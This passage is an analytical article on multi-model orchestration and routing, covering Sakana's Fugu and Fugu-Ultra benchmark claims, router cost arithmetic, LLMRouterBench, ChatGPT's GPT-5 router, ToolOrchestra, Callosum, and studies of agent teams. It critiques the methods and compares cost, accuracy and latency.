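| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solve the problem | None |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | Solve the problem | None |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Combine the two attempts | Steps 1 and 2 |

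Both attempts were partly wrong. Gemini used the wrong base value for a defence statistic, while GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule of the game. In the third step, Gemini identified the correct parts of each and combined them into the right answer.

Sakana trained Fugu-Ultra by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of plans, and the system carries them out. A plan earns 0 if the system can't read it, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. The training method, GRPO, then compares each plan with the others in its group:

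advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If four plans receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes plans like the first more likely and plans like the last less likely.

The rewards for Fugu and Fugu-Ultra do not include cost or time, so a successful five-step plan earns the same reward as a successful one-step plan. The five-step limit only loosely restricts cost, because each worker may use tools any number of times within its step.

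### Why the workers can't see everything

When a worker uses tools, it builds up a record of commands, files and error messages. If the next worker reads that whole record, it tends to continue in the same direction and so adds little as a second opinion. Sakana AI calls this *orchestration collapse*. To prevent it, each worker in a plan sees only its own actions and whatever its access list allows.

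A task from SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for repairs to real software projects, illustrates the benefit. Teleport, an access-control program, returned an error when a user added a second device for one-time passwords. Opus 4.8 traced the problem through the server's code and got stuck. Fugu-Ultra then asked GPT-5.5 to take a fresh look. GPT-5.5 found that the server's error was a symptom of a fault in how the user's own program handled two things at once. With that result, Opus found the right repair.

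Isolated workers may repeat one another's searches. To limit this, Sakana isolates workers only within the current plan. When the user sends another message and Fugu-Ultra writes a new plan, its workers can see the tool records of earlier plans. The system also has to track which worker made each tool call so that the result goes back to the right one.

Plans can also include having one model check another's work. In another command-line task, GPT-5.5 built a server for Python packages and reported that it was reachable. Opus 4.8 then reviewed the work and found that the reply had come from a leftover process, not the new server. GPT-5.5 used Opus's findings to finish the job.

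These are all successes that the company selected. The report doesn't say how often a second worker turned a right answer into a wrong one, or how often a fresh run of the first worker would have found the same fault.

### Choosing who writes the final answer

In the *Heroes* plan, Gemini handled the last step. On a difficult geometry question, Fugu-Ultra had Gemini and Opus try first and gave GPT-5.5 the last step. Gemini and Opus disagreed about one whole number, and GPT-5.5 settled it by redoing the calculation.

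Other systems, such as Fusion, always use the same model for this step. Fusion works much like Mixture-of-Agents and comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Sakana AI argues that such systems struggle to beat their final model on subjects where that model is weak. This is plausible, because a weak final model can spoil good proposals. But the report includes no comparison with Fusion or with a version of Fugu-Ultra that has a fixed final model.

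### The results in June 2026

The table compares both versions with whichever of the three named workers did best on each test. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
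| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder problems) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) |
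| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beats the best worker model on seven tests, ties on one and loses on three. Its clearest gains are in programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, it leads by 0.2 points, or five questions out of 2,500, which could easily be due to chance.

A simple average over the 11 tests helps to separate two sources of gain, although the tests are too different for it to mean much by itself. GPT-5.5, the best single worker overall, averages 70.5, and Fugu-Ultra averages 74.4. Using only the best single worker for each test would give an average of 72.8. About 2.4 points of Fugu-Ultra's 3.9-point lead could therefore come from matching workers to kinds of test. The other 1.5 points would have to come from choosing workers well within a test, or from combining, checking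 and repeating work.

Plain Fugu averages 71.9, which is better than any one worker but worse than picking the best worker for each test. Its largest shortfall is on SWE-Bench Pro, where it scored 59.0 even though it could delegate to Opus 4.8, which has a reported score of 69.2. GPT-5.5's reported score is 58.6, close to Fugu's, so Fugu may have sent GPT-5.5 too much of the work.

Another possibility is that the workers were tested with better tools, since their scores came from the companies that made them, while Sakana ran its own models with a minimal set. If so, Opus would also have scored lower with Sakana's tools, and Fugu-Ultra's lead would be larger than it looks. Running Opus with those tools would settle the question.

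### Where the comparison scores came from

This problem affects most of the table. According to the report's appendix, the workers' scores on four of the tests came entirely or almost entirely from their makers. On most of the others, they came from public leaderboards or from both sources. LiveCodeBench Pro was the only test on which Sakana ran all the workers itself, and Fugu-Ultra led by 2.4 points there.

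Sakana also changed the test software for two benchmarks. It updated three packages for SciCode because the old versions could mark correct programs as wrong, and it altered the program that runs the answers for LiveCodeBench for a similar reason. Both changes sound reasonable, but the workers' scores came from outside organisations that may not have made the same changes. Fugu-Ultra has its largest lead, 4.7 points, on LiveCodeBench. It doesn't lead on SciCode, even with the updated packages.

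The report also compares Fugu with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two more capable models that were not among its workers. NDTV's *A Japanese AI System Reportedly Beat Claude 5 On Certain Benchmarks* reports that Mythos Preview scored 94.6 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 95.5 for both versions of Fugu. The test has 198 questions, so the difference is about two correct answers.

### The research experiment

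In AutoResearch, an AI agent repeatedly edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps each change that improves the result. Sakana AI had Fugu-Ultra and three single models each run 123 such experiments, which took about 14 hours per model on one H100 GPU, and repeated the process three times. The measure was bits per byte, which is lower when the small model predicts text better. The report anonymises the single models.

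| System | Average of three runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 | 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 | 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 | 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 | 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Fugu-Ultra's lead over Model C is 0.0007, well under half the standard deviation of its own runs. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0013, so the lead could easily be chance. The report says that Fugu-Ultra improves consistency. Its scores did vary less than Model B's, but they varied more than Model A's or Model C's. The systems had the same budget of experiments and GPU time, but the cost of running the agents was not matched.

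Some of the other demonstrations showed larger differences. In one, each system wrote a program to recover the reading order of characters scattered across old Japanese letters. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1 over 25 pages, compared with 0.642 for the best single model and 0.473 for Fugu. The systems improved their programs by scoring them against an expert's reading order, and the report describes no separate pages for the final test. A program could therefore have been fitted too closely to these 25 pages.

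In another demonstration, Fugu-Ultra and three single models each wrote a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. Fugu-Ultra's program solved all 300 test cubes in an average of 19.72 moves, and one single model's program also solved all 300, averaging 19.76. The other two programs crashed, but each model had only one attempt.

### What it costs, and the missing comparison

The technical report has no figures for cost, tokens or delay on any of the 11 tests. Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, lists Fugu-Ultra at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and more once the context exceeds 272,000 tokens. These prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task, which also depends on how many tokens the workers use.

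Customers have paid the rate of the most expensive model involved for plain Fugu, and from January 2027 they will pay a fixed $5 and $25 in most cases. Unlike a router built to save money, Fugu therefore doesn't necessarily lower the bill when it uses a cheaper worker for an easy turn. Switching workers also has a hidden cost, because the KV cache doesn't carry over. Sakana charges ten times as much for new input as for cached input on Fugu-Ultra, which suggests how expensive switching can be.

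The best evidence on cost and delay comes from individual users. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected several early reactions:

- Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, called Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow". His usual programming tests took 30 minutes, and the results fell short of Fable's.
- A user on the $20 monthly plan spent a five-hour allowance on one request. The resulting game needed seven or eight rounds of repairs before it would run.
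- Another user, Mark Santos, had Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.8 each build a copy of the mobile game *Crossy Road*. Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85. He preferred the Opus version.

Santos's trial shows that using several models does not always cost more than using one. A single model can spend a long time on its own mistakes, and an early check by another model may save money. But the trial covered only one task, and Santos liked the cheaper result less.

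A stricter test would give the best worker the same money as Fugu-Ultra to attempt each task repeatedly and choose among the results, as Self-MoA does. The report has no such baseline. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of the tasks, and Fugu-Ultra scored 4.5 points higher than Opus. Repeated runs of Opus would match Fugu-Ultra if they solved about 15% of the tasks Opus had failed and still solved all the others. That seems possible, since software repairs often come with tests that can expose a bad attempt.

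Running Fugu-Ultra with copies of a single worker would also help separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of organising their work, which the reported gains combine. Fugu-Ultra's plans include second attempts, reviews and division into subtasks, all of which could help even if every worker were Opus. The two effects are hard to separate on the *Heroes* question, for example, because Gemini carried out two of the three steps.

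Even this would leave out training costs. Sakana presents orchestration as a way to improve performance without more training compute, and for Sakana that is true. But the system depends on several very large models that other companies paid to train, so its success is not evidence that combining models can replace training very large ones.

### Later versions

Sakana has updated Fugu several times since June. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports that newer workers raised scores by up to 7.9 points at the same price. It also claims that Fugu-Ultra now beats Fable 5, which it still doesn't use as a worker, on complex programming and reasoning. The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* notes that all the figures came from Sakana and nobody had independently verified them.

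The gain from v1.0 to v1.1 doesn't show that the orchestrator improved. If the new workers alone outperform the old ones by a similar amount, the benefit of combining workers stayed about the same.

On September 11, the company released Fugu-Ultra v2 and Fugu Max, a version designed for low cost that draws on its largest pool of workers. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) emphasizes open models, whose parameters anyone can download, including Nvidia's Nemotron family. By Sakana's figures, Fugu-Ultra v2 has the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests. One of the five is the company's own test, based on its internal programming work. None of the five was in the June table, so these results don't show how much v2 improved on the first version or whether its lead over single models grew.

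Fugu-Ultra v2 also lacks some of the newest models. Its training ended on August 28, and its workers do not include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Sakana AI expects to need about two weeks after a new model's release to train and evaluate an updated Fugu, while a customer who uses single models can switch on the first day. During those weeks, an orchestrator that leads by a few points can fall behind if a new model improves by more than its lead.

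### Workers that other companies can withdraw

A large part of Sakana's case for Fugu is that it does not depend on any one supplier. According to NDTV, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them because the US government had asked it to end access for all foreigners. Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, uses this as an example of the risk of depending on one company, and says Fugu will send work elsewhere if a provider restricts access.

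Removing a worker from plain Fugu is technically simple, because the system can ignore that worker's score. Customers can exclude particular models, for instance to keep their data away from a certain company. Adding a worker is harder, because the selection head needs a new output and the engineers have to measure what the new model is good at. Customers can't change Fugu-Ultra's set of workers. Sakana AI says this is because the system's performance relies on all of them.

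The service could keep running after losing a worker but perform worse. Among the three workers named in June, removing Opus 4.8 would lower the best score on SWE-Bench Pro from 69.2 to 58.6, and removing GPT-5.5 would lower the best score on MRCRv2 from 94.8 to 87.9. Removing Gemini would matter less, since the largest drop would be 2.8 points, on SciCode. Sakana didn't test either version with a worker missing. A specialist is hardest to replace on the tasks where it contributes most, so a system that gains a lot from mixing models also has more to lose when one becomes unavailable.

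Having three suppliers also gives less protection than it seems to if all three can fail together. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American companies, so a single US export rule could cut off a customer abroad from all three worker models. Open models are a better safeguard, because no one can take back parameters that a company has downloaded. Sakana AI says Fugu-Ultra v2 no longer relies on individual proprietary frontier models, but it has not published the system's scores with open models alone, which would be the most useful evidence for that claim.

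Customers also become dependent on Sakana itself. The company keeps secret which workers handle a request and how they divide it, so a customer can't tell whether a bad answer came from the orchestrator, one of the workers or a recent change of workers. Sakana does not yet offer the service in the European Union, where it is still working to comply with data-protection law and other rules.

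## Giving each step to the cheapest model that can do it

Sakana built Fugu to give better answers than any single model, and left cost out of its rewards. Many other mixed systems are designed only to match a strong model's quality for less money or in less time. They send easy work to a cheap model and the rest to the strong one. The uniform alternatives are to send everything to the strong model or everything to the cheap one.

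### The arithmetic of a router

A router can make two kinds of mistake. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) calls them *under-routing*, sending a request to a model too weak for it, and *over-routing*, paying for a strong model when a cheap one would do.

Suppose a cheap model charges 1 cent per answer and can handle 60% of requests, while a dear model charges 10 cents and can handle all of them. The router costs 0.1 cents per request and misroutes 10% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones. A check that costs 0.5 cents catches every bad answer from the cheap model, and the system then retries with the dear one. For 100 requests, the bill is:

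- 10 cents for the router.
- 87 cents for the cheap model, which gets 54 easy requests and 4 hard ones, and for checking its 58 answers.
- 460 cents for the dear model, which gets 6 easy requests by mistake, 36 hard ones directly and 4 hard ones as retries.

The total is $5.57, compared with $10 for using the dear model throughout. In general, the router saves money if

a × C > r + q × (c + v)

C and c are the prices of the expensive and cheap models, v is the price of a check, and r is the price of the router. The router tries the cheap model on a share q of requests, and a is the share of all requests that the cheap model then answers well. The left side is the money saved by using the expensive model less, and the right side is what the system spends to achieve that saving. In the example, the system saves 5.4 cents and spends 0.97 cents.

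The table changes only the expensive model's price. The last column is for a *cascade*, which always tries the cheap model first instead of using a router.

| Dear model's price | Saving, 10% misrouted | Saving, 30% misrouted | Saving, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 44% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 cents | 35% | 24% | 30% |
| 3 cents | 22% | 12% | 10% |
| 1.5 cents | −11% | −19% | −40% |

The price gap between the models matters more here than the router's accuracy. *Brick* (2026) points out that a cascade pays for every answer it rejects. When the expensive model costs ten times as much as the cheap one, those rejected answers add relatively little to the cost, and the cascade does as well as a good router. They add much more when the gap is small, and the user also has to wait for each failed attempt. With 10% misrouting, a router stops saving money once the expensive model costs less than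 1.8 times as much as the cheap one.

All this assumes a perfect check. Without any check, the router's cost falls to $4.88 per 100 requests, but 4 of the 100 answers are wrong. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by assigning a cost to each failure. In the example, the unchecked router is cheaper overall than the expensive model if each wrong answer does less than $1.28 of damage. A bad film recommendation may do less damage than that, but a mistake on a tax return would do more.

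Routing a step to a more expensive model can also make the result worse. *Smart Model Routing* notes that a small model tuned for a narrow domain can beat a much larger general one in that domain, so a router should choose models by their measured performance on each kind of task, not by price.

### Routers against always using one model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested routers against the simplest uniform baseline, which is to send every question to the best single model. They ran 13 large models on 10 tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, instruction following and tool use. The routers learned from 70% of the questions, and the other 30% gave the scores below. (The costs are totals for that 30%.)

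| System | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for everything | 66.0% | $125.60 |
| Qwen3-235B for everything | 55.7% | $6.93 |
| Avengers-Pro, highest-scoring setting | 68.6% | $123.62 |
| Avengers-Pro, a cheaper setting | 66.2% | $87.34 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 |
| Best model for each test, chosen in hindsight | 69.2% | $126.26 |
| A correct model for each question, chosen in hindsight | 85.7% | $23.04 |

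The best router, Avengers-Pro, sorts questions into 64 groups by meaning and picks a model for each group. The router itself needs no neural-network training. At best, it scored 4% higher than GPT-5 in relative terms, or matched GPT-5's score for 31.7% less money.

About 1.9 points of Avengers-Pro's 2.6-point lead over GPT-5 came from SWE-Bench, a test of software repair. GPT-5 scored 17% on it, against 35% for Claude Sonnet 4, and Avengers-Pro learned to send those questions to better models. It also gained on two other tests and scored slightly below GPT-5 on the remaining seven. A developer who knew that a job was software repair could have had much of this benefit without a router.

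FrugalGPT, which chose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, did worse than random routing. Sending 44% of questions to GPT-5 at random and the rest to Qwen would have cost the same and scored about 60.2%, half a point more than FrugalGPT. RouteLLM chose between the same two models and scored about 3 points more than a random mix that would have cost the same as RouteLLM.

OpenRouter's automatic router, a commercial product, had the weakest result. It scored 49.7% on the nine tests it could be run on, for $82.31. On the same nine, GPT-5 scored 65.6% for about $107, and Qwen3-235B scored 57.6% for about $3. The router could not have chosen Qwen3-235B, which was not in OpenRouter's pool of models, but it could have chosen GPT-5 more often.

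Later comparisons had similar results. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found that most commercial routers do worse than a random choice between two well-chosen models, and that their decisions are barely related to how hard a question is. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compared four open-source routers with fixed policies and found similar success rates. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the mid-priced model slightly beat the strongest one, 81.0% to 79.7%. The router Aurelio scored 81.3%, mostly because it used the mid-priced model by default.

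People keep building routers because, as the last row of the table shows, perfect choices would beat GPT-5 by 20 points for less than a fifth of the money. Some of that gap is luck, since one of 13 models will often guess right on a question that none of them understands, and no router can predict a lucky guess. But routers also miss real differences between models. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that they learn which models are strong overall but struggle to tell which will solve a particular hard question. In a second test by Li and colleagues, with 20 small models, there were no more than three correct models on 12% of the questions. Avengers, the version of the router that ignores price, got only 25% of those questions right.

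A router could optimise for delay as well as accuracy and price. On τ²-Bench, two models with similar scores and costs had estimated delays of 262 and 32 seconds. Li and colleagues knew of no router that takes all three into account.

### The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

The largest public trial of routing began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. ChatGPT analysed each query and sent it to either a fast, cheap model or a slower, more expensive *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before it answers.

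The launch went badly in two ways. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much weaker than it was. OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without notice, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. Many users wanted GPT-4o back, and by August 12 paying customers could select it again.

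In September, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, for safety. Willison quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional. Routing happened message by message, and each switch was temporary.

On December 11, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model by hand. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the automatic router. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because many preferred a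 quick answer to a better one.

The router could save little money on these users, because almost all of them would have used the cheap model without it. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, raising the share of reasoning answers from 1% to 7% makes the average answer about 50% more expensive. The same router would save a lot of money compared with sending everything to the reasoning model. OpenAI does not seem to have published any test of the router against either model alone, so it is unclear how much better the answers became.

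### ToolOrchestra: a small model that calls larger ones

A router like ChatGPT's makes one choice per message. Many tasks have steps of unequal difficulty, and Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a small orchestrator to choose again at every step. The group, mostly at Nvidia, started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The result, Orchestrator-8B, works in a loop:

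1. It reads the task and the results so far, and reasons about what to do next.
2. It calls one tool, which may be a web search, a program that runs code, or another language model such as GPT-5 or a mathematics specialist.
3. It reads what comes back and starts again, for up to 50 turns.

Like Fugu-Ultra, Orchestrator-8B was trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, but its reward includes price and delay. A wrong answer earns nothing, however cheap or quick it was. A right answer earns more if it was cheap and quick compared with other attempts at the same task, and if it used the tools the user prefers. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices during training so that the model could not just memorise one good combination.

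They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), τ²-Bench, and FRAMES, whose questions each need facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Costs and delays are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
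| Untrained Qwen3-8B with the same | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B with the same | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Orchestrator-8B scored 2 to 3 points higher than GPT-5 with basic tools, at 30% of the cost and 41% of the delay. The comparison with the untrained Qwen3-8B is more informative because the two systems differ only in training. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 six times per task and cost almost as much as GPT-5 alone, with worse results. Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 only 1.6 times per task and made more use of GPT-5-mini and of searches in a local document index. Access to a mixture of models was therefore not enough to improve results. With that access, GPT-5 kept delegating to GPT-5-mini and lost 14 points on HLE.

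Su and colleagues also limited each system to 10, 20, 50 or 100 turns and compared their HLE scores at the cost each reached. Orchestrator-8B scored highest at every budget, which comes close to a matched-budget test. But its advantage in accuracy is less certain than its advantage in cost. OpenAI's published score for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench is 84.2, higher than Orchestrator-8B's, and the researchers could reproduce only 77.7. They also left out an obvious uniform baseline, GPT-5-mini with basic tools. Orchestrator-8B used GPT-5-mini slightly more often than GPT-5, and GPT-5-mini might have come close to the same result by itself.

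The score also depends on which models are available to call. When Orchestrator-8B was given a set of models it had not seen in training, which included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5, its score fell from 37.1 to 22.0 on HLE and from 80.2 to 48.8 on τ²-Bench, while the cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still beat the untrained orchestrators with the same set, so its skill at choosing models carried over. Later work such as *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator and includes cost in the reward.

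### Callosum: different models on different chips

Callosum, the company behind the theory of maximum heterogeneity, mixes both models and chips. At a conference in 2026, Bertagnoli presented the company's results from two workflows.

The first answers questions about very long documents. Models often do worse as the prompt grows, particularly when the answer depends on information spread throughout the text, as when adding up every row of a table. *Recursive language models*, which came out of MIT in October 2025, avoid putting the document in the prompt:

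1. The system stores the document in a file.
2. A model reads the question and writes short Python programs that search the file and cut out the relevant parts.
3. It passes each part to another copy of itself, which answers or divides the part further.

Callosum changed the third step so that the system picks a model and a chip for each part instead of using the same model throughout.

On OOLONG, a test of long documents, Bertagnoli's baseline was a recursive GPT-5 model, which took about 2,000 seconds and cost about $3.75 a task. With sub-models on Cerebras chips, Callosum's system was five times faster and seven times cheaper, at roughly 54 cents a task. On SambaNova chips, it was three times faster and twelve times cheaper, at roughly 31 cents. The company says accuracy matched the baseline.

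Because the baseline was also recursive, the saving can't come from recursion. But Callosum changed the model and the chip together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating them would take four combinations:

| | Ordinary GPUs | Cerebras or SambaNova |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Baseline | Missing |
| Smaller open model | Missing | Callosum's system |

Callosum can't run GPT-5 on chips of its choice, since OpenAI has not released the parameters. Testing the open model on ordinary GPUs would be easy, though, and would show a buyer most of what they need to know. If both reported results used the same sub-models, moving from SambaNova to Cerebras made the system 1.7 times faster and 1.7 times more expensive. That would suggest that the choice of chip mainly trades money for speed, and that most of the saving over GPT-5 comes from using a smaller model.

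The second workflow is the browsing agent that zooms in on pictures of web pages, here used for shopping. An 8-billion-parameter vision model, Qwen3-VL-8B, zooms in and prepares the new view. A larger model, either GPT-5.2 or Kimi K2.5, does the harder reasoning about what to do next. Callosum reports that pairing Qwen3-VL-8B with GPT-5.2 cost $0.22 a task, compared with $0.83 for GPT-5.2 alone, and was three times faster.

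Bertagnoli says that the small model was 43 times cheaper and 11 times faster on the steps it took over. For the whole task to become 3.7 times cheaper and three times faster, those steps must have made up about 75% of GPT-5.2's original cost and about 73% of its time. These shares are close, so the claims are at least consistent with each other. The claims also imply that about three quarters of the expensive model's work was simple, which may not be true of other tasks.

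Other figures from Callosum are inconsistent. A chart in its written account puts the OOLONG baseline at $3.20 instead of $3.75, and the account's text and charts give different per-step prices and speed-ups. DCVC, a Callosum investor, says a Llama 70B model on Cerebras matches GPT-5 at a fifth of the cost, while Bertagnoli says a seventh. The discrepancy in per-step prices matters least, because even if the vision model were only 20 times cheaper on its steps, the whole shopping task would still be 3.4 times cheaper.

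The pair of Qwen and Kimi was 18 times cheaper than GPT-5.2, but much of the saving probably comes from leaving GPT-5.2 out. On LLMRouterBench, an earlier Kimi model cost almost nine times less than GPT-5 for the same questions. The uniform alternative to this pair is Kimi alone, and the pair was only 1.3 times faster than that.

At first, Callosum's engineers decided by hand which steps the small model should take. Bertagnoli says that software now estimates each step's difficulty and predicts the best model and chip for it. He did not say which method produced these results, and a manual assignment of steps that suits one test may not suit another.

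All the measurements come from the company, and no outside group seems to have repeated them. The paper by Artis and colleagues gives a theory of why mixing should help but doesn't test these workflows. Norrsken VC's *Building the intelligence system for the next era of AI* announces a $100 million funding round and the launch of Callosum's orchestration software, so customers may soon be able to run the missing combinations themselves.

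### When prices fall

How much a router saves depends on the price gap between the expensive model and the cheap one, and that gap keeps changing. In the example with 10% misrouting, cutting the expensive model's price from 10 cents to 3 reduces the saving per request from 4.4 cents (44%) to 0.65 cents (22%).

A new model can also remove the reason to use a more expensive one. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index in the summer of 2026, compared with 60 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. A router that still sent its hardest requests to Fable 5 would have cost more to run, with no better results on that measure.

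Improving the cheap model has a similar effect. In the example, the cheap model fails on 40% of requests, so the unchecked router is worth using instead of the cheap model alone if a wrong answer costs more than about 11 cents. If the cheap model's failure rate falls to 5%, that threshold rises to 30 cents. As the threshold rises, using the cheap model for everything becomes the best policy for more uses.

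A strong small model can leave a router that learns from examples with too few questions that need a larger one. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of a set of everyday instructions, and all three routers trained on such data learned to choose it every time. Always choosing the smallest model did well on those instructions but scored only 54% on MMLU, where choosing the best model for each question would have scored about 82%.

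Routers also need upkeep. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) warns that a router trained on a fixed set of models becomes outdated when providers add, remove or update them. Providers can remove models quickly. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to remove the two original GPT-5 models, Instant and Thinking, from ChatGPT six months after their launch.

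The cost of that upkeep doesn't fall with the price of tokens. If retraining and testing a router costs $100,000 a year and the router saves 4.4 cents per request, it needs about 2.3 million requests a year to break even. If all token prices fall tenfold, the router saves the same percentage but needs about 23 million requests a year to break even. A large service may still reach that easily, but a small one may spend less by testing the available models every few months and sending every request to the one that offers the best value.

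## What coordination and checking cost in teams of models

A router sends each request to one model, so the models never have to work together. In a team of agents, several models work on one task, so they have to divide it, exchange findings and arrive at a single result. The system still has to check whether that result is right.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT measured the overhead of coordination by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tasks, tools and prompts. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, so the study provides little evidence on whether different models work better together than identical ones.

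### One agent and four kinds of team

Each agent was a language model working in a loop. In each turn it took an action, such as a web search, and read the result before choosing the next one. Teams normally had three workers and one of four structures:

- *Independent*: the workers never communicate, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- *Decentralised*: the workers exchange findings and debate them over several rounds.
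- *Centralised*: an orchestrator divides the task, reviews what the workers return and combines it.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also send messages to one another.

The first version of the study tested 180 configurations, each a combination of one model, one structure and one benchmark. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four benchmarks: Finance Agent (research questions for a junior financial analyst), BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts spread across websites), PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) and Workbench (office tasks such as managing email and calendars). The latest version has 260 configurations. It adds SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), but uses only 20 tasks from each.

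### Whether the budgets matched

The paper's descriptions of the budgets don't fit together. According to one passage, the single agent and the teams had the same maximum number of turns. According to a table, they had the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per task on average. But the listed settings allow a single agent 10 turns, the three debating workers 27 between them and the workers in a centralised team 45. The measurements from the first version also point to unequal spending:

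| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Extra turns | – | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Success per token, relative to single | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

If every system had used the same number of tokens, the last row would show the same pattern as the first, and the centralised team would be at 0.99. Its figure is 0.32, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. This extra computation may explain part of any gain, so the teams' losses are stronger evidence than their gains.

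Averaged over the four benchmarks, no team did much better than a single agent. The decentralised team did best, scoring 1.1 points more than the single agent but taking 3.6 times as many turns.

### Gains on finance, losses on planning

The results behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. The table shows the relative difference between each team's score and the single agent's. The last two rows are averages of the published results for individual models.

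| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +2% | −6% | −19% |

On Finance Agent, the centralised team raised the score from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8% (80.9% in the paper's first version). On PlanCraft, every team scored lower than a single agent, with relative losses ranging from 39% for the hybrid team to 70% for the independent team. Neither of the two benchmarks added in the latest version showed a gain comparable to that on Finance Agent.

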